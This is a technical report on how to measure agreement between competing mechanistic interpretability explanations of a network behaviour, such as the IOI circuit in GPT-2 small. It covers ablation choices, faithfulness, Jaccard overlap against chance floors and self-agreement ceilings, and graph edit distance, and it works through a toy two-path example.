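# How to score agreement between two mechanistic explanations of the same behaviour

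## What a mechanistic explanation claims and when two of them compete

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine and alter the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. In a typical study, they pick one narrow behaviour, find the internal parts that cause it, and describe the computation those parts carry out. That description is a mechanistic explanation of the behaviour. Two teams can study the same behaviour and reach different explanations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of a single mechanism. It took a third paper to establish that each was partly right and that differences in experimental method had made the two incomparable. Anyone who wants to rely on such explanations, for example to certify a medical system,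 needs a way to measure how far two of them agree, which first requires working out what each one claims.

### The network as a graph

The usual test model is GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and blocks add their outputs to a running total, which later heads and blocks read.

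Because the outputs add up, we can draw the network as a computational graph. The nodes are heads and MLP blocks (or, at a finer grain, single neurons or features), and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph, usually small, that runs from input to output and that a researcher thinks is responsible for some behaviour.

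The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Its task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". The score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), IOI has since become the most widely used task in the field.

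Wang and colleagues' explanation starts from a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They assign these steps to 26 attention heads. "Duplicate token" heads detect that "John" has already appeared. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) pass this information to the end of the sentence, where they steer the "name mover" heads away from "John". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, which is now "Mary". The circuit has four other classes of head. Two detect the repetition by another route, one makes the correct answer less likely, and the last, called backup name movers, takes over when the regular name movers stop working.

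### Taking parts out

To test a claim like this, researchers overwrite activations, the numbers a node outputs on a given input. Ablation means replacing a node's activation with something that lacks the information of interest, and three replacements are common.

Zero ablation replaces a node's activation with zeros. This is easy but rather crude, since zero has no special meaning inside a network and later nodes may depend on the node's usual output as a constant offset. Mean ablation uses the node's average activation over a reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, like "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This average keeps what the sentences share (a name comes next) and loses what varies (which name). Resample ablation uses the node's activation on one other input, such as one of those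 three-name sentences.

The choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain that the IOI circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all under zero ablation, while mean ablation preserves that context, so the circuit only has to pick the name. Two researchers who ablate differently may therefore be explaining slightly different behaviours without noticing.

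Resample ablation is one use of a more general technique, activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second prompt, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one.
3. See how far the output has moved.

In the milk sentence, changing the second "John" to "Sally" leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Copying a head's activation from the Sally run into the John run tests whether the model depends on that head's information about the repeated name. Copying in the other direction tests whether the head's information is enough to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are asymmetric and can pick out different parts of the model.

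Faithfulness is the standard test of a whole circuit. The researcher leaves the circuit alone, ablates everything outside it, and checks how much of the behaviour survives. With mean ablation, the 26 heads produced a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which Wang and colleagues report as 87% of its performance. Hanna and colleagues use a normalised score that allows comparison across tasks,

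(m − b′) / (b − b′),

where m is the circuit's score on the task, b is the full model's score on the normal ("clean") inputs, and b′ is its score on the altered ("corrupted") ones. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole network. A score of 0 means that it does no better than a network that saw only the corrupted input.

A high faithfulness score shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour under that ablation, but not that the network has no other way of producing it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this among the field's basic limitations: a researcher who has found a computation that matters can't easily tell whether it suffices or is one of several that jointly produce the behaviour. For example, in the IOI paper, Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the answer.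 It came about as close to the full model as the 26-head circuit did, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the larger one.

### Where, what, and incompatibility

The IOI explanation consists of two separable claims, one about where the computation happens (these 26 heads) and one about what the computation is (the three steps). *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) formalises this division by defining an explanation, or "computational abstraction", as a pair (S, τ), where S is the circuit and τ maps activations in the circuit to values of the algorithm's variables. In the IOI case, one variable could be the position where the repeated name first occurs, and τ would map the output of the duplicate token heads to its value.

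The mapping has to be consistent. Computing the network's next activation and then translating it into a state of the algorithm should give the same result as translating the current activation first and then running one step of the algorithm. Without this requirement, almost any explanation of the heads would pass.

Many researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the field's work into these two phases. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for a place where it might be running. With either approach, two explanations can disagree about which algorithm the same parts of the network run, or about which parts run a given algorithm.

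Méloux and colleagues count both as conflicts. They define two explanations as incompatible if they have the same explanatory goal and simplify the network in the same way but posit different computational abstractions. The first two conditions rule out the many explanations that differ without competing. For example, explanations of how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object and how it makes verbs agree with their subjects have different goals. Explanations at different levels of detail simplify the network differently, and both can be true.

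The standard way to sort the second kind is by the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels. The computational level is the function a system computes, the algorithmic level is the steps it uses to compute it, and the implementation level is how the physical or numerical parts carry out those steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every network has at least one correct explanation at the implementation level, which is a full trace of the arithmetic on a given input. The trace amounts to a proof that the network gives its output for that input, but it is nearly useless to a reader and does not compete with the three-step algorithm.

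A less extreme case comes from the IOI circuit itself. At a coarse grain, the S-inhibition heads suppress the repeated name. Looking closer, Wang and colleagues found that these heads send two signals, one carrying the identity of the name and one carrying its position, and that position has the larger effect. The finer account fills in the coarser one. A real competitor would be a claim at the *same* grain, for instance that the heads send only the identity signal, and their experiments count against that. (Different levels do not make two accounts safe from each other, though. If the fine-grained steps, put together, fail to add up to the coarse-grained story, at least one of the two is wrong, and the definition above doesn't catch it.)

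Much of the field has tacitly assumed that each behaviour has one mechanism, or nearly one, and that conflicts of this kind therefore get settled. Chen and colleagues call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis and argue that it is false. Méloux and colleagues tested it by exhaustive search in very small networks, and in one network they found more than 45,000 explanations that met the field's criteria.

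### Agreement is not accuracy

Agreement between explanations A and B is different from the accuracy of A, which is measured by comparing A with the network. Faithfulness is a measure of accuracy. Hanna and colleagues warn against treating agreement as a substitute for accuracy, a particular risk when B is a published circuit that people already trust. They compared two automated circuit-finding methods. Both found circuits that shared most of their nodes with reference circuits, but one method's circuits were more faithful than the other's.

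Two explanations can also agree with each other and both be wrong about the model. Recent figures on IOI let us put a lower bound on how often this happens. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, split their test prompts into those that GPT-2 small answers correctly and those that it gets wrong, then measured how often each circuit gives the same answer as the model. The circuits included the manual one, which has 26 heads, and one from ACDC, an automated method that removes edges as long as each removal barely changes the output. Under mean ablation, all the IOI circuits they tested matched at least 97.3% of the model's correct answers, but the manual circuit matched 15.2% of its errors and the ACDC circuit 11.8%.

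The test allows only two answers, the two names in the sentence, so a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors must give the correct name. The manual circuit gives the correct name on 84.8% of the model's errors, and the ACDC circuit does so on 88.2%. Both circuits must therefore give the correct name on at least 73% of the errors, so on those their answers match each other but differ from the answer of the model they are supposed to explain.

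It is debatable how worrying this is. The errors are rare, 884 in 100,000 prompts, and may cluster where the two names nearly tie, so that a small distortion flips the answer. But the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close calls. The gap does depend on the ablation. With resampling, the two circuits match 40.6% and 24.8% of errors, and the guaranteed overlap drops to about 35%. The strongest evidence that the manual circuit lacks something real is that adding heads at 63 selected positions raised its match on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% in a fresh test, while lowering its match on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points.

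Two explanations can also agree because they draw on the same source. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which the language model GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit by listing the "canonical heads" from earlier work and tutorials. If an AI agent with that knowledge reports the published circuit, the match is weak evidence that it examined the network.

### The two-path example

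Real circuits are too large to compute every measure by hand, so this report uses a toy network for comparison throughout. It has one input, x, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two nodes, P and Q, each copy x. The output is max(P, Q), which always equals x because P and Q always hold the same value.

According to explanation A, x reaches the output through P, and according to explanation B, through Q. As circuits, A consists of the edges x → P and P → output, and B of x → Q and Q → output.

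Wang and colleagues used a network of this shape, two identical circuits joined by an OR, to show why faithfulness is not enough. (On zeros and ones, max is the same as OR.) Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the standard example of Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. Either rock would have broken it, so the breaking doesn't depend on either throw alone. Overdetermination is a problem for interpretability because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues, several incompatible explanations will fit when several mechanisms really are sufficient.

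To measure A's faithfulness, keep P and ablate Q. The result turns on what goes into Q:

| Replacement for Q | Output when x = 0 | Output when x = 1 | Matches the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Value from a random input | 0 or 1, equally often | 1 | 75% |
| Mean (0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

With Q at zero, the output is max(x, 0), which equals x, so A appears perfect. With resampling, Q takes the value of a second input x′, drawn independently, and the output is max(x, x′). This is wrong in one of the four cases, when x is 0 and x′ is 1, so A scores 75%. The drop is larger on the normalised scale, because a network fed only random inputs is right half the time, and A therefore scores (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The mean-ablation figure counts only exact matches, and a rule for rounding 0.5 could change it. B's scores are the same as A's in every row, because the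 network treats P and Q alike.

Zero ablation makes both explanations look better than they should because zero is the only value that max ignores, so setting Q to zero removes its effect on the output. A random value is sometimes 1, and a 1 in Q forces the output to 1 whatever P holds. If the network relied on P alone, no value in Q could change the output.

Wang and colleagues address this with a second criterion, completeness. A circuit is complete if it and the full network still behave alike after any set of parts K is removed from both. If K is P, explanation A has nothing left and, under zero ablation, always outputs 0, while the full network still has Q and outputs x. A is therefore incomplete, as is B for the same reason, and only the circuit containing both paths passes. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit also fell short on this criterion. A targeted search found sets of heads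 whose removal left the circuit's logit difference as much as 3.09 away from the model's, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference.

Circuit-finding methods can return A or B more or less by accident. When an ablation switches a path off cleanly, dropping one of two redundant paths makes the circuit smaller without reducing its faithfulness, so a method that favours small circuits will drop one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the variation between runs of such methods to this. It is less certain that large models contain anything as clean as the toy. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown two components of a large language model to be fully redundant while both were active, and that overlapping contributions usually add up, which leaves each of them detectable. The backup name movers come close,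 but they take over only after the regular ones fail. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the regular name movers, the logit difference fell by just 5%.

A and B are incompatible under Méloux and colleagues' definition because they have the same goal, simplify in the same way, and place the same algorithm (copy x) in different parts of the network. Whether they contradict each other still depends on how they are worded. "P is enough" and "Q is enough" are each true when the other path is silent. "The network uses P and not Q" and "the network uses Q and not P" contradict each other, and both are false.

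## Overlap of components and connections

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count the parts they share. Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union, is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The overlap score runs from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. The parts compared can be edges, nodes or single neurons, and the choice affects the score even in the two-path example. The table compares explanation A (the path through P) first with explanation B (the path through Q) and then with the circuit that contains both paths.

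| Parts counted | A and B | A and the both-path circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 0/4 = 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Inner nodes (P, Q) | 0/2 = 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| All nodes, with input and output | 2/4 = 0.5 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Explanations A and B place the computation in entirely different parts of the network, but their overlap score is 0.5 if we count the input and output nodes. Every circuit contains those two nodes, so sharing them isn't evidence of agreement.

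When one of the circuits serves as a reference, precision and recall give more detail than the Jaccard score. Precision is the share of the candidate's parts that belong to the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's parts that the candidate contains. Against the both-path circuit, A has an edge precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, because all of its edges are in the reference but it contains only half of the reference's edges. Its Jaccard score is 0.5, the same as for a candidate that contains the whole reference plus an equal number of wrong edges.

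### Rankings, weights and ties

Most automated methods give every edge an importance score and keep the highest-scoring ones. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much patching each edge would change the output, which avoids a separate run of the network for every edge. Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a variant that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input.

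Since the cut-off is arbitrary, it can make sense to compare the rankings directly. Hanna and colleagues take the top n edges of each list and divide the number in common by n. This differs from Jaccard overlap, which is only a third for two lists of equal length that share half their entries. EAP's ranking of the full set of edges agreed with exact patching better than EAP-IG's did. But EAP-IG agreed better on roughly the first 50 edges, which helps explain why its circuits were generally more faithful. Most edges hardly affect a given task, so agreement about their order matters little.

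Weighted Jaccard goes a step further and uses the scores themselves:

J_w(A, B) = Σ min(a_e, b_e) / Σ max(a_e, b_e),

where a_e and b_e are the sizes of edge e's scores in the two explanations and the sums run over all edges. If every score is 0 or 1, this is ordinary Jaccard.

In the two-path example, the weighted version gives the opposite result. Suppose both researchers score an edge by replacing the value it carries with its value on the opposite input and recording how far the output moves. When x is 1, changing the edge x → P makes P fall to 0, but Q keeps the output at 1. When x is 0, the same change makes both P and the output rise to 1. The edge therefore scores 0.5 on average, and by symmetry so do the other three. If both researchers publish all their scores, they agree perfectly, with a weighted Jaccard of 1. If each instead publishes a single path and they differ only in how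 they break the tie, one keeping the path through P and the other the path through Q, their overlap is 0.

Tied scores can also make two networks appear to share a mechanism. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with 1,024 attention heads to predict the next step of short formal proofs. They compared an ordinary network with a sparse one, in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The ten highest-ranked heads in each had a Jaccard overlap of 0.666, but many heads had equal scores, and the code took tied heads in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same ones in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

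### The floor: overlap by chance

A raw Jaccard score means little without knowing what unrelated circuits would get. Suppose two circuits each contain k of a network's |E| edges, chosen at random. Each edge in the first has a k/|E| chance of being in the second, so they share about k²/|E| edges. Together they cover 2k edges minus the shared ones, and dividing gives

J ≈ k / (2|E| − k).

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Two random circuits of 200 edges overlap by about 0.003, and two of 10,000 edges by about 0.18. Chance overlap is much higher for nodes because there are fewer of them. Two random sets of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads overlap by about 0.10.

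To judge whether a given overlap could be a coincidence, Hanna and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. If the network has N parts and the circuits have n and K of them, the probability of sharing exactly s is

C(K, s) · C(N − K, n − s) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding this up over all values of s from the observed one upwards gives the p-value. For two circuits of 26 heads, ten shared heads would be significant (p ≈ 0.005), although the Jaccard overlap is only 0.24 and each circuit has 16 heads that the other lacks. The test can rule out coincidence, but a significant result is compatible with a good deal of disagreement.

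Published overlaps are often well above this chance level. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings taken from published code, 7,561 of which yielded a circuit. The mean overlap between pairs of circuits was 0.14, about 45 times the chance level for circuits of the median size (200 edges). Mahale points out that beating chance is not much of an achievement when chance is this low, and the median pair shared only 4% of its edges.

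The 4% figure probably overstates the disagreement, because Jaccard overlap can't exceed the size of the smaller circuit divided by the size of the larger. Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. From the reported counts, about 18% of pairs compare a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one, and such a pair can't score above 0.001 even if the small circuit lies inside the large one. Mahale found that circuit size had also distorted three other pooled statistics in the same study.

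Random edges are also too weak a baseline. Real circuits tend to be concentrated in the parts of a network that are active on every task, so a fairer baseline is the overlap between circuits for *different* behaviours. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), EAP-IG circuits in Google's Gemma-2 models overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 between tasks at the level of whole components, and the circuits for IOI and for a Boolean logic task were identical. At the level of single neurons, the overlap between tasks was at most 0.19, apart from one pair of closely related tasks. If two teams working on one behaviour in Gemma-2 reported an overlap of 0.7, it would therefore be strong evidence that they had found the same mechanism if they had compared neurons, but no evidence if they had compared components.

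A high overlap score can be misleading because random selections may score almost as high. Sheng and Fu's results show this for groups of similar connections, which they compared in addition to heads. When they ran the extraction twice on the same network, the top ten groups overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, while random selections of matching size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

### The ceiling: a method's agreement with itself

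Two teams can't reasonably be expected to agree more closely than one team agrees with itself, so the natural ceiling is the overlap a method achieves when rerun on the same network with fresh data.

The most detailed figures come from Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them instruction-tuned. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a phrase like "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. They searched for a circuit using each of 100 bootstrap datasets, made by drawing prompts with replacement from the original dataset. They also tried new datasets of the same general kind and paraphrases of the prompts. The figures are mean Jaccard overlaps between the edges of the resulting circuits.

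| Model | Task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
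| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
| Mean | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

On the bootstrap test, a method compared with itself scores, on average, a little over half the maximum. Even this overstates the consistency, because GPT-2 small's perfect score on agreement comes from a circuit with a single edge. Without that row, the bootstrap mean drops to 0.50.

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism survives changes of wording. They may be right, but the bootstrap circuits were also much worse. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, they disagreed with the model's answer 66% of the time, against about 15% for the circuits from new datasets and paraphrases. Part of the extra variation may therefore come from a failing circuit search,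 so 0.39 seems unsafe to treat as the ceiling for circuits that work.

Some of the instability comes from the network itself. Using exact patching on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeds the mean. When a cut-off is applied, a small change in score can add or remove an edge, and in a small circuit one edge has a large effect on the overlap. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of only 5/9, or 0.56.

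The mean can also hide separate clusters of overlap scores. Overlaps between bootstrap circuits for GPT-2 small sometimes formed such clusters, which suggests that the search was switching between different circuits. In the two-path example, if a method chose between P and Q by coin toss, half the pairs of runs would overlap completely and half not at all. The mean would be 0.5, although no pair would have that overlap. The spread of the overlaps is therefore worth reporting along with the mean.

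Changing the settings reduces overlap more than changing the data does. On the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven configurations of EAP and its variants with the most typical circuit of the set. One configuration's circuit overlapped with it by 0.086 on Greater-Than, and another's by 0.071 on IOI. Two teams that use the same family of methods with different defaults might find circuits that overlap by no more than 0.1.

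The overlap between repeated runs of one method depends partly on how much overlap chance alone would produce. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that gives 13 circuit-finding methods a common interface. It also reports an overlap of 0.83 across three resampled runs of EAP-IG on Llama-3.2-1B and IOI. Méloux and colleagues report 0.39 for the same method, model and task. But the CircuitKIT test compared nodes, and its circuit kept 371 of the 528 available. Two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.54. Méloux and colleagues compared edges, and their circuits were tiny by comparison, so their chance overlap was close to zero.

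Better methods can raise the ceiling. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a variant of EAP-IG called CEAP. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at every step between the corrupted and clean inputs, whereas CEAP weights each gradient by how far the edge's activation moved in that step. Over four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least about as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. (A method could score a perfect 1 by returning the same edges whatever the data, so it matters that CEAP's circuits were also about as faithful.)

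Wu and colleagues also extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups, and a better method may not increase that overlap. This is hard to reconcile with the high paraphrase scores in the table, though those scores came from circuits averaged over whole datasets, and Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the agreement task. A ceiling measured on one set of templates may not apply to circuits found with differently phrased prompts.

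Some apparent disagreements shrink when overlap is compared with a ceiling. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) sorted prompts into bands and extracted several circuits from each. Circuits from different bands overlapped imperfectly, but so did circuits from the same band. Same-band pairs shared only 8 to 55 more edges than cross-band pairs, in circuits of 400 to 3,600 edges, so the imperfect overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model handles them differently.

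### Overlap and whether the circuit works

Even if two circuits overlap well above the floor and close to the ceiling, one may not be able to stand in for the other. Hanna and colleagues tested whether such circuits are interchangeable and based their warning about overlap on the result.

One study compared nine tasks, using for each the smallest circuit found that reached at least 85% faithfulness. Each task's circuit was tested on the inputs of every other task, and the results were scaled so that a task's own circuit scores 1. The reasoning was that if the model uses the same mechanism for two tasks, each circuit should work on the other's inputs.

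Over all pairs of tasks, transfer faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with node overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap. Much of this correlation comes from easy cases, so these figures are weaker evidence than they appear that overlap is a good proxy for transfer faithfulness. Most pairs of tasks have little in common and near-zero transfer, while a few are nearly identical, such as variants of Greater-Than that use prices or number sequences, and have high overlap and high transfer.

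Moderate node overlap does not reliably predict how well one task's circuit performs on another task. The circuits for naming a country given its capital and for naming a thing's category (hypernymy, for instance "gems" for diamonds) had a node overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both scores. The circuits for the price and sequence versions of Greater-Than had a similar node overlap, 0.64, but each performed well on the other's task.

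Circuit size accounts for much of the asymmetry. The hypernymy circuit was much larger than the others, so it was more likely to include what another task needs, and it also did moderately well on two further tasks. Recall can show when one circuit contains much of another. Hanna and colleagues found that it reflected the hypernymy circuit's broad coverage, but it also predicted transfer between pairs of tasks where there was little.

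Overlap can also fail to predict faithfulness because a few edges are decisive. The edge from the input to the first MLP block is often crucial, and a circuit without it can fail no matter how many other correct edges it includes. On subject–verb agreement, EAP missed this edge and returned completely unfaithful circuits until it was allowed 1,000 edges. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more than EAP-IG's with the circuit from exact patching, yet only EAP-IG's was faithful. On IOI, the smallest EAP circuit to include 90% of the nodes in the manual circuit had a faithfulness of zero.

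CircuitKIT's validation study shows a similar pattern in more recent methods. Seth and colleagues ran six of them on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared each method's top 15 nodes with 15 heads from the published circuit. They measured faithfulness both by patching in corrupted activations and by zero ablation.

| Method | Overlap with known heads | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, zero ablation |
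|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.429 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 0.429 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| IBCircuit | 0.200 | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| ACDC | 0.071 | 0.208 | 0.039 |
| CD-T | 0.000 | 0.894 | 1.000 |

The first three methods belong to the same family and found nine, nine and ten of the 15 known heads. Their faithfulness under zero ablation ranges from 0.217 to 0.883, and the method that found ten known heads scored worst. CD-T, which traces contributions forward through the network without using gradients, found none of the known heads but has the best faithfulness under zero ablation.

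This table is limited evidence because it comes from a single random seed, and the three related methods differ only under zero ablation, the crudest of the replacements. The overlap column covers each method's top 15 nodes, while the faithfulness columns cover the larger circuit it returned, so nodes further down the ranking could account for some of the spread. CD-T's overlap of zero is also partly due to the reference list, which contains only attention heads. Since 12 of CD-T's top 15 nodes were MLP blocks, it could not have scored above 3/27, or 0.11. Still, anyone judging these methods by overlap with the known circuit would have chosen EAP-GP and rejected CD-T.

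Some researchers now report overlap and transfer together. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how protein language models, which are trained on amino-acid sequences, fill in a missing piece of a repeated segment. They found circuits for exact and approximate repeats and compared them by Jaccard overlap, recall and transfer over five resampled runs. The approximate-repeat circuit was larger and contained most of the exact-repeat one. It worked fully on exact repeats, while the exact-repeat circuit worked less well on approximate ones. Recall and transfer both show this asymmetry, which Jaccard overlap alone could not show because it is the same whichever circuit comes first.

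Hanna and colleagues suggested narrowing the gap with a measure that accounts for each edge's importance, such as a weighted graph edit distance. They urged researchers to publish edge scores so that others could compute it.

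## Graph edit distance and other distances between graphs

Graph edit distance, the measure that Hanna and colleagues suggested adapting to circuits, is the lowest total cost of turning one graph into another. The permitted operations are inserting, deleting and substituting nodes or edges, where substituting a node means changing its label. *Approximating the Graph Edit Distance with Compact Neighborhood Representations* (2023) gives the standard definition:

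GED(G, H) = min Σ c(eᵢ).

Here c(eᵢ) is the cost of operation eᵢ, and the minimum is over all edit paths, which are sequences of operations that turn G into a copy of H.

The user chooses the edit costs, and the distance in the two-path example depends on that choice. Explanation A runs through P and explanation B through Q. If node names don't matter, both are the same three-node chain and the distance is 0. If changing a name costs 1, relabelling P as Q gives a distance of 1. If the rules forbid renaming and every other operation costs 1, we have to delete P and its two edges and then insert Q and its two edges, so the distance is 6.

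| Cost rule | A to B | A to the both-path circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Names ignored | 0 | 3 |
| Renaming costs 1 | 1 | 3 |
| No renaming | 6 | 3 |
| Only edges count, nodes fixed | 4 | 2 |

The cost rule even determines which circuit A resembles more. A is closer to B when renaming has a low cost, but closer to the circuit with both paths when renaming has a higher cost than three insertions. A low renaming cost suits researchers who want to know whether two explanations propose the same kind of computation, and a ban on renaming suits those who care where the computation happens.

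The last row covers the usual case, in which both circuits come from the same network. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) defines a circuit as a function that assigns 1 or 0 to every edge of the model's computational graph. The distance between two circuits is then the number of edges that one includes and the other doesn't. Dividing this distance by the number of edges in at least one of the circuits gives one minus the Jaccard overlap, so edit distance here differs from overlap only in that it depends on circuit size. For example, two 10,000-edge circuits that share 9,900 edges are 200 edits apart, as are two 100-edge circuits that share none.

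The count also depends on how finely we divide the network. The same paper splits each attention head into key, query, value and output nodes, so a disagreement about whether one head feeds another can count as up to three edges.

### When the nodes have no common names

Edit distance becomes more useful, and much harder to compute, when two explanations use different units. One team might describe a circuit of attention heads and another a circuit of learned features, which are activation patterns found by training a separate network, or the teams might have studied different models. Counting differences then requires first deciding which node in one graph corresponds to which node in the other.

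*MATA* (2023) explains that the edit distance is the lowest edit cost over all matchings of the nodes. Two circuits with 26 nodes each have about 4 × 10²⁶ one-to-one matchings. Computing this distance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. According to *A Quadratic Assignment Formulation of the Graph Edit Distance* (2015), it is also APX-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the distance to arbitrary accuracy unless P = NP. Exact methods search through partial matchings or solve an equivalent optimisation problem, and *Graph edit distance* (2015) notes that the literature reports them only for small graphs.

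*Computing Optimal Assignments in Linear Time for Approximate Graph Matching* (2019) describes the usual way to approximate graph edit distance, a method by Riesen and Bunke. They fill in a table with the cost of replacing each node of the first graph with each node of the second, including an estimate of the cost of reconciling their edges. A standard algorithm then finds the lowest-cost assignment in time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. This assignment yields a valid edit path, though perhaps not the lowest-cost one, so the result can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it.

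Another way to avoid computing edit distance is to use a graph kernel, a similarity score computed from summaries of each graph, such as counts of small patterns. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) compares machine-generated decision graphs with reference versions. Edit distance was intractable for some of these graphs, so the paper uses a kernel based on shortest paths. A kernel that counted patterns of three to five nodes was not useful because it gave every condition a similarity above 0.95.

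Circuits are often small, so computing time is probably a lesser problem than the matching, which is itself a hypothesis about the network. If we ignore names, A and B are at distance 0 because the minimum-cost matching pairs P with Q. That is reasonable here, since both nodes copy x. But the distance would still be 0 if Q computed 1 − x, because the graphs record only connections. Any two explanations of the form "one node carries the input to the output" would match. We could base the cost of a substitution on how differently the two nodes behave over a set of inputs, but then most of the evidence for agreement would come from that comparison and little from the graph.

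Softer matchings have the same problem. *A Provably Convergent and Practical Algorithm for Gromov--Wasserstein Optimal Transport* (2026) studies a method that spreads each node's weight over several possible partners, matching pairs of nodes that are close together in one graph to pairs that are close together in the other. The method can sometimes recover a correspondence even when all the labels have been scrambled. But swapping P and Q in the both-path circuit leaves every connection unchanged, so no purely structural method can distinguish them.

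Experiments have given different results on how much information the names carry. In *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026) built graphs for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with one node for each layer and token position. They linked nodes whose patching effects rose and fell together across prompts, then used a classifier to identify which of two ways of corrupting the prompts had produced a given graph. The classifier's accuracy was 100% with named edges and 50%, which is chance, with a summary of the graph's overall shape that left out the names.

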